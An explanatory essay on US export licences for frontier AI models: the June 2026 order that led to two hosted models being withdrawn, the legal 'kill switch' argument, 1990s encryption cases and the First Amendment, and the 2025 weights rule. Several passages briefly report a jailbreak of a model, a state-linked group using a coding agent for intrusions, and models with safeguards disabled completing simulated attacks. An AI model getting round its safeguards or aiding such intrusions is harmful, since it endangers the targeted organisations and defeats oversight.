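# Export licences for frontier AI models and the power to switch a model off

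## How an export licence can switch off an AI model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could receive or use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone. General access returned after about 18 days.

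Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies mostly sell such models as hosted access. The customer sends text through an app or a programming interface (API), and the model runs on the provider's servers and returns an answer. The customer never holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are needed to run it. When a government stops hosted access to a model, customers lose the use of it that same evening, whereas a ban on exporting machine tools leaves the tools already abroad in place. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the effect of the June order "a global kill switch", and the phrase has remained in use. It refers to a power to make a model unavailable to its users, not to devices for halting an AI that malfunctions.

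### What a licence controls

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern American system from 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. The State Department now licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

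The most familiar controls apply to particular items. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 3,000 entries on BIS's Commerce Control List. BIS gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number. Whether a listed item needs a licence usually depends on where it is going; certain jet-engine technology needs one for every country except Canada. Other controls apply to particular users, such as the companies and individuals on BIS's "Entity List", or to particular uses. Under what lawyers call "catch-all" controls, an exporter who has reason to suspect that a product will help somebody build a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon needs a licence even if the product is not on any list.

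The list was of little help to Commerce for AI models in June 2026, because the administration had declined to enforce the one entry its predecessor wrote for model weights, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department instead used a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies and a control on military-intelligence uses and users. According to the text BIS publishes, that control covers six named countries, including China and Russia, and a few others such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications under it "with a presumption of denial". Exporters may still apply, but that presumption makes the licence requirement close to a ban.

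When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law counts the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) calls this a "deemed export". The definition covers source code but not object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, together with any organisation that is neither formed under US law nor set up to do business in the US. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a foreign person. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the applications it received, according to Fergusson and colleagues. BIS's *Deemed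 Exports* lists universities and research institutions among the usual applicants. Research that scientists ordinarily publish and share is exempt, as is, generally, software that its maker has published without restriction.

### A private letter instead of a public rule

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by amending the EAR. It publishes the amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the new requirement binds everyone who deals in the item. The President has to notify two committees of Congress in advance and explain the reasons. But BIS can also create a requirement for one company by writing to it. ECRA allows BIS to inform persons "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence, and exporters call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The letter is private and takes effect immediately.

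Lawyers mention speed most often as the advantage of a letter over a public rule. The advantage is real but easy to overstate, because BIS can also make public rules quickly. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control work from the general statute that provides for public notice of new rules, a chance to comment, hearings and review in court. Bullock and colleagues recount that in October 2023 BIS brought in a rule against two of Nvidia's AI chips within days of announcing it. Besides saving time, a letter spares BIS from having to state a general standard. A public rule has to describe an item in terms that fit every company's version of it, while a letter can name one company's product and give no reasons. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed did not explain why the restrictions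 were necessary. It only gave the order: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". A rival with a similar model could not have learned from it how dangerous a model had to be to face restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests a public alternative, a temporary entry on the control list (the 0Y521 series) with technical thresholds that all developers could read.

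BIS has used such letters before to control chip exports. On 26 August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for certain chips bound for China and Russia, and public rules followed that October. In April 2025 it wrote to Nvidia and its competitor AMD about less powerful chips made for the Chinese market. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), BIS probably chose letters in 2025 so that it could act before Chinese buyers stockpiled the chips. BIS told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". About three months later the government dropped it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it had served as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing, as Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reported.

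The June order was also open-ended. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) reports that it was to stay in force until BIS sent another letter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) records that a letter from Lutnick ended it less than three weeks after the first letter. Commerce had written to chip makers fairly regularly about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls a letter covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented.

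American law gives a company that applies for a licence several procedural safeguards. BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through three committees, all within 90 days, and may reach the President. If BIS refuses the licence, it has to give its reasons, and the company can appeal. None of these safeguards apply to the earlier decision to require a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from the other departments and that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

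### Weights, hosted access and outputs

A control on an AI model might cover its weights, hosted access to it or its outputs. Who loses what depends heavily on which of these the government picks.

The weights fit export law best. They are the technology itself, and a foreign power that obtained them could run the model without safeguards, alter it or study it to build a competitor. A control on weights stops a provider from giving them to a foreign company or copying them to a data centre abroad. Ordinary customers would notice no change, since the weights behind the service they use never leave the provider's servers. The control would instead cut off the provider's own engineers who are foreign persons and work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein adds that in the short run it could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw that worried the government.

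A control on hosted access cuts off every customer who is a foreign person, whatever country they are in, even though none of them receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown reads the June order this way, and Anthropic acted on the same reading. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows such a control, a dispute reflected in the title of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Outputs are the answers a model gives. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a trial in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions about weapons to models from four leading American developers. Each model answered questions on at least one category of weapon with information that would probably count as controlled.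 The testers built nothing to check the answers, so the trial does not show that the answers work.

A control on outputs is in principle the narrowest, because it cuts off only the foreign person who asks for controlled information, and only from that answer. To apply it, though, the provider would have to know who is asking and classify each answer as the model writes it, a job that takes an expert hours. The same paragraph might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export when it reaches a South African in the United States, and be forbidden outright to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Civil liability is strict, so a provider is not excused because a customer tricked the model. A cautious provider would end up refusing whole subjects to everyone, even though the control was aimed at a few foreign users.

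### The argument in four premises

The same spread from some users to all of them, on the scale of a whole model, gives the kill-switch argument its force. It can be put in four premises:

1. The users of a hosted frontier model hold no copy of it.
2. The law makes serving some of those users depend on a licence.
3. One office can impose that condition at once and without a hearing.
4. The provider cannot separate the users whom the condition covers from the rest in the time it has.

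Therefore that office can take the model from everyone.

The conclusion also assumes that the provider will obey, which is a safe enough assumption. A criminal violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A provider is therefore unlikely to keep serving all its customers while it works out which ones are foreigners.

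The other premises are easier to undermine. Users hold no copy because companies choose to sell their best models that way, and publishing the weights would change this. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, and no later letter to the developer can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges for states without a frontier developer of their own, because they regard access to the American models as a privilege that Washington can withdraw in days, even from allies. They warn that relying on open-weight models is more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

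Premise 2 would be false if the rules did not cover hosted access. A provider could then keep the weights in the United States, bar some of its own engineers from them, and go on serving customers in Toronto and Seoul. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote access. If the bill became law, the premise would be much harder to dispute.

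Congress could make the third premise false by requiring a process, such as agreement from other departments before BIS sends a letter, written findings, or a chance for the company to answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued when the company complied, called for a similar statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would protect users less the later it took place. If the hearing came a month after the letter, BIS could still keep a model switched off for that month.

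Finally, a provider with reliable identity checks could no longer claim that it cannot sort its users. The checks would have to be better than those websites commonly use. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not be enough, because the law sorts people mainly by citizenship and residence status, so the provider would need to know the immigration status of a customer in Ohio. Anthropic said that it had deployed the recalled model to "hundreds of millions of people". A provider can vouch for a few dozen organisations that it knows by name much sooner than for that many people.

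If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, its American users would have kept Fable 5, but a bank in Frankfurt would still have lost it. The first three premises are therefore enough to cut off foreign users, and identity checks don't protect them. Published weights protect anyone with the hardware to run them, whatever their nationality.

### Why a government might want such a power

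A provider of hosted access can always switch off its own model. The licence requirement gives the government a way to impose its decision when the provider disagrees, and defenders of the June order say this is what happened. Rozenshtein reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks says a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

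Whoever was right about that jailbreak, there is a serious general case for a power that can be used quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how cheap an attempted intrusion has become. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and that the agent had done an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 for a full attempt. By July the strongest closed models, with their safeguards disabled for the test, were finishing a comparable exercise six or seven times in ten. Such attacks can run in parallel and around the clock. If someone finds a general way past a model's safeguards, a procedure that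 gives the departments 90 days to debate will finish long after the harm is done.

Anthropic says in its statement that it does not believe perfect resistance to jailbreaks is currently possible, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anyone who accepts this has reason to want a quick way to withdraw a model, and Anthropic does say that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. ECRA lists among its aims the ability "to swiftly interdict unapproved transfers".

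The evidence supports a power to act quickly better than it supports using export licences to do so. The campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski describe exploited unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without anyone withdrawing a model. Withdrawal also achieves little where a comparable model stays on sale, and ECRA treats unilateral controls as generally less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources. Export law concerns foreign persons, but a jailbreak works equally well for a criminal in the United States. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Otherwise, Americans with accounts could have kept using the model and the jailbreak.

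## Encryption licences in the 1990s and the free speech question

Washington had tried to control software through export licences before the June order. Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated encryption programs as munitions. These programs scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The department was concerned about intelligence gathering. American agencies listened to foreign communications, and a State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide theirs.

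The best-known person affected by these rules was Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer who released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Copies soon spread over the internet to other countries, and federal investigators looked into whether this counted as exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the investigation in January 1996, after about three years, without charging anyone. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the main court opinion on these controls, mentions Zimmermann along with a man the government found had broken the rules by posting an encryption program online, and a professor who withheld his own work for fear of the rules.

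In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, regulated them under the EAR. The rules were still stricter for encryption than for other software. Encryption was not covered by the exemptions for published software, ordinary research and products that foreigners could already buy elsewhere. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. Source code on a floppy disk needed a licence, but the same code in a printed book did not. MIT Press had already printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Commerce reserved the right to control printed code too, if a reader could easily scan it into a computer.

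### Stronger encryption in return for a promise

Companies could already export mass-market products with 40-bit keys fairly easily. With the move to Commerce, the administration offered to let them export 56-bit keys as well. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, which takes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as long for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit one. In return, companies had to promise to develop products with "key recovery", in which somebody other than the user keeps a means of reconstructing the key, so that officials with legal authority can read the messages. The offer ran for two years. Commerce gave permission for six months at a time and renewed it only if the company was keeping to its plan.

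No American law required key recovery in products sold at home. Export licences let the administration press for it anyway, since a company that built key recovery for its foreign customers would probably sell the same product to Americans. In 2025 the government used chip licences to put pressure on Beijing, but in 1996 it used encryption licences to bargain with the applicants over the design of their products.

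In a 1996 National Research Council report quoted by the Ninth Circuit, vendors said they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had an incentive to keep their dissatisfaction to themselves. Despite this power over vendors, the administration achieved little by asking for key recovery in return for 56-bit exports. Key recovery never became standard, and the administration dropped the condition at the end of 1998.

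### Prior restraint and the three safeguards

A licence to publish raises a constitutional problem that a licence to ship jet engines does not, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Licensing concerns them because people who need an official's approval start to censor themselves, and because an official can easily hide a bad reason for refusing a licence.

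The leading case on the procedure such a licence needs concerned a cinema. Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have passed the film, but convicted him anyway for failing to ask. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction. The Court did not abolish film censorship. It held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance, provided that it gave them three safeguards:

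1. The censor has to go to court to stop a film, and has to prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
2. Any ban before a judge rules must be brief, for a period fixed in advance, and may only preserve the status quo.
3. The courts must give a final decision promptly, because even a mistaken refusal discourages the exhibitor for as long as it stands.

Maryland's film censorship law provided none of these safeguards. The board had no deadline. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and could not show the film while the case was pending. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal lasted, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, which is a good reason to require a censor to justify its decisions to someone else.

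### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything without a hash function, a standard mathematical component that Bernstein had left out. He meant it partly as a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could use a hash function to encrypt.

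In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in the government's appeal. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. A scheme for licensing source code therefore had to limit officials' discretion and supply the *Freedman* safeguards, and the Commerce Department's scheme did neither. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. They could appeal only within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time".

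The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code did, not with any ideas in it. The majority answered that expression keeps its protection even if it is slightly functional. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting encryption code was mostly conduct, because a few academics discuss the code but nearly everyone else wants to use it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

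The majority in *Bernstein* wrote that much software surely expresses nothing, and it gave no opinion on object code. The ruling is often cited for the slogan that code is speech, which the majority did not say. It binds no court today, because on 30 September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in a short order, also called *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). Commerce then changed its rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, and he lost in 2003 because the trial judge held that he lacked standing to sue. Some later accounts say instead that the government settled.

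Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy of the book would need one if it contained the controlled software. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be allowed to accept foreign students into his class. Sharing the programs with them could have counted as a deemed export.

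In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* with Bernstein's judges that the First Amendment protects source code. But it gave more weight to the code's function, which it thought might justify regulation. The court discussed "intermediate scrutiny", under which a restriction has to serve an important interest and the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". The judges thought national security could justify the controls under that test, but the evidence before them did not settle whether it did. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Neither appeal produced a lasting decision on whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

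### Why the controls loosened in 2000

A rule issued in January 2000 overtook both cases. It let companies export most retail encryption products, of any key length, after a single technical review. Anyone who freely published source code had only to notify the government. The general licence requirement remained for every country except Canada, but with much wider exceptions.

By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. Foreign programmers could write it too, and copies of PGP had circulated abroad for years. Online shops, banks and their overseas customers needed it. The 56-bit keys in the 1996 offer had also become too weak. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found one in under three days. More than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill that would have lifted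 most of the controls.

It is harder to say how much the litigation contributed. The administration announced the change in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented him, credits the case with changing the regulations. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the commercial explanation is plausible too, and a government that expected to lose in court could have rewritten its procedures without removing controls on so much encryption.

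### Are model weights speech?

Like encryption code, model weights are software whose effects a government may fear, but people do not write weights and cannot read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, bases his argument on this difference. Courts in the 1990s protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand without running the model or analysing it with other software, and they are mainly used to tell a machine what to do. Rozenshtein therefore argues that they resemble object code, which the *Bernstein* majority did not rule on, and that distributing them is not generally speech.

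People can learn something from a model's weights, but that does not make sharing them speech. Rozenshtein borrows this argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* on the ground that everything expresses information about itself. Selling padlocks is not speech, even if the best way to explain a padlock may be to hand somebody one. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about weights, but think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss.

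Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Under strict scrutiny the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule, and it usually loses. Paradis argues that a language model's weights are data representing a body of human speech, and that people decided what to include and how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms on a vast scale. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis also argues that weights can be protected even though people can't read them, because the music on a compact disc is protected and nobody can read the pits on the disc.

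The analogy with the disc is weaker than it looks, because a model produces sentences that nobody chose, while a disc plays back a song that someone recorded. Paradis concedes that models abstract far more than ordinary compression does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference relevant. His argument is stronger where a government dislikes a model's opinions. If officials refused licences to models trained on newspapers they disapproved of, they would be punishing the choice of training data itself. A licence that depended on whether a model can break into computer networks would have much less to do with editorial judgement. His argument also covers only language models, and he accepts that restrictions can sometimes survive strict scrutiny in national security cases.

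Rozenshtein's own argument, however, has an exception that matters for a kill switch. He allows that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He does not think this helps people who want to distribute weights, since most users reach models such as ChatGPT and Claude through the cloud and don't need the weights. The June order cut off that cloud access, which gives users a complaint that a control on weights alone would not.

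### Whether outputs are speech

Users lose a model's answers, so their claim depends on how the First Amendment treats outputs. In a 2024 Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield doubt that outputs are anyone's speech. They point out that a chatbot can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm although its engineers know nothing about them. Its makers built it to say almost anything, including things that neither they nor the user believe, so the three argue that its outputs are not a message from one person to another. In a separate law review article, Salib still gives outputs some protection, of the weaker kind that covers loudspeakers and other tools for speaking and listening. All three agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

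Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that an AI system's writing is speech, not conduct, and that letting the government decide what a model may answer is clearly the worse alternative. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has rights of its own, but think that a person who uses one to write something keeps the protection any writer has. They cite the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that the Supreme Court has protected even the words of foreign propagandists and of the dead, because living Americans have an interest in receiving them.

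The listener seems to me the best place to rest the claim.

A free speech claim based on readers' rights requires only that the government has cut off a reader's access, as the June order did to millions of Americans. The claim does not depend on whether a machine can speak or whether its makers meant what it wrote.

### The June order under the three safeguards

If a court accepted this and held that supplying a model's answers is protected activity, it would matter little that the order was aimed at foreigners, because the Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that cutting an American speaker off from a foreign audience also raises a First Amendment problem. The court could then test the order against each of the *Freedman* safeguards.

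*Burden of proof.* Commerce did not go to court or prove anything before the restriction began. Anthropic had to stop and apply for a licence, under a policy that presumed refusal. That fails the first safeguard, though the government could answer by citing a 1990 case about business licences in Dallas. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the three safeguards in that case, but some of the justices would have excused the city from going to court, because a business that needs a licence to operate is likely to sue on its own account. An AI company likewise has much more at stake in its newest model than a cinema owner, who may not bother to fight over one film.

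*Freedman* requires a restraint to be brief, to have a limit fixed in advance and to preserve the status quo. The order lasted 18 days, far less than the months that films waited in Maryland, but it had no end date, so Anthropic could not have known in the first week how long it would last. Applying for a licence would have raised the same problem as in *Bernstein*, a 90-day timetable that can end with referral to the President. The order also changed the status quo, because both models were already in use, whereas a film board holds back a film before anyone has seen it.

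Nothing in the procedure guaranteed a prompt decision by a court. Anthropic could have brought a constitutional claim itself, but no rule required a judge to decide it within days, and the models would have stayed off in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order.

So the order clearly fails the second and third safeguards, and it fails the first on the stricter reading. The government's better defence is that *Freedman* does not apply. As Mark and Scher explain, a licensing scheme does not need these safeguards if it is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. The Supreme Court said so in 2002, after *Bernstein*, and courts have since upheld several restrictions on software as neutral rules about what the software does. Commerce could say that it was concerned with hacking, not opinions. But a neutral rule normally has a written standard, and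 Lutnick's letter contained none. The Ninth Circuit remarked that it is difficult to tell whether a scheme is neutral when officials have unlimited discretion.

The government can also block publication on national security grounds, but only if it shows that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It persuaded a trial judge of something like this in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Even then, the government went to the judge before blocking the article. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative AI risks would meet the standard.

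### Safeguards whatever the courts decide

The courts could take years to settle any of this. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. A year earlier, Mark and Scher had similarly advised lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly, and to write clear standards, quick decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government into the scheme from the start.

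Safeguards are sensible even for someone who agrees with Rozenshtein about weights. If the courts decide that weights are not speech, the government will have followed a fairer procedure than it had to. If they decide the opposite, they may strike down a scheme without safeguards just when the government needs it. Safeguards also matter for speech about policy. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. A company that fears a letter about its next model may keep quiet about policy, as the encryption vendors did, whatever the legal status of its weights.

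*Freedman* permits a short ban while a judge considers the matter, so Commerce could still act on the first day. This addresses the obvious objection about speed, which Mark and Scher themselves raise when they worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. It provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their dispute and a decision within two days of the hearing's end. On a similar timetable, Commerce might have had to defend the June order before a judge within a week or two of issuing it.

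A judge would find a jailbreak harder to assess than a book, especially if some of the evidence were secret, and might defer to the officials. The safeguards would also leave the officials' power in place. Maryland rewrote its film law after losing to Freedman and, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, continued to censor films until 1981.

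## The 2025 US rule on model weights

BIS issued its first control on AI model weights in January 2025 as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long rule mostly about AI chips. The control exempted any weights that a developer had published, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s had treated putting a program on the internet as exporting it. BIS issued the framework a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

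BIS added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of AI models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more mathematical operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, or to pass them to another company within a foreign country. BIS would presume refusal unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries.

The rule singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model for a foreign power to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, and rivals can work out much of the rest. Producing the weights takes months on thousands of advanced chips, which the rest of the rule restricted. Whoever holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that people would then use the model to design weapons, attack computer networks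 or run mass surveillance. A single theft would be enough, because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

No published model was known to exceed the threshold at the time. BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now, because small research groups could test the models for safety and small firms could build products on them, such as translation tools. People could also train a published model further without making it subject to the control, as long as they added no more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That limit would rise if the main threshold did.

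### Counting operations

BIS explained the count with a single layer of a neural network that has *N* weights. Passing one item of training data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the weights takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* items therefore takes about

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

In a language model, *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters (another name for weights) trained on 34 trillion tokens comes to

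6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>

which is just over the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens the same model would come to 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and its developer would not have needed a licence under 4E091. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for those *N* is the number in use.

BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the limit by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. Suppose a company spent 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations training a small model, mostly on text written by a closed model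 that had taken 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Both models are under the limit on their own, but the small one would count as at least 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Developers plan how many operations they will use before they start training, so they could tell months ahead whether they would need a licence. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing evidence that models of a given design generally improve when developers use more operations to train them. It offered to consider better measures later.

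As designs and training methods improve, however, developers can get a more capable model out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models over time. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers, although some models do better when they work on a question for longer. It doesn't distinguish a model trained mainly on computer code from one trained on novels. It also gives no information about safeguards, so it could not have revealed the jailbreak that the administration gave as its concern in June 2026.

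### A threshold that could only rise

BIS did not want to restrict closed models weaker than ones anybody could download, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. It therefore tied the threshold to the best published model. Officials or exporters would estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that did equally well on a range of common benchmarks. If the estimate was more than 10<sup>26</sup>, it would become the new threshold, and later improvements in training methods could not lower it.

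Suppose matching the best open-weight model would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company with a closed model trained using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could then export the weights without a licence under this entry. An exporter could make that judgement itself if BIS, the US AI Safety Institute or the Department of Energy had published an opinion it could rely on. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

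The BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described this as an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. The control list itself is looser, because it compares training operations rather than capability. A company with better, secret methods might use 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to build a model well ahead of anything published, and that model would still be exempt. The provision also gave foreign developers some influence over American controls. BIS did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese company could have raised the threshold by releasing a strong enough model.

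### Allies, foreign staff and models trained abroad

Twelve of the 18 partners were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies with headquarters in these places or in the United States could receive controlled weights without a licence and keep them anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Eligibility depended on where the parent company was based, so a Brazilian firm's subsidiary in Berlin did not qualify.

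In return, the company storing the weights had to protect them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, lists the conditions. The data centre had to meet a demanding federal standard for cloud security and have an outside assessor check it every year. The server area could have no windows, and the data centre needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which would exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

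The company also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to monitor how much data could leave through each connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, tightly secured interface. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 500-billion-parameter model above takes up a terabyte, which a thief could remove in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection carries far more than that, so the limit is strict. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the security conditions.

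BIS exempted permanent staff of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so that the control on weights would not cut off developers' own foreign engineers. For example, a French engineer employed by an American developer in San Francisco could have kept working as before.

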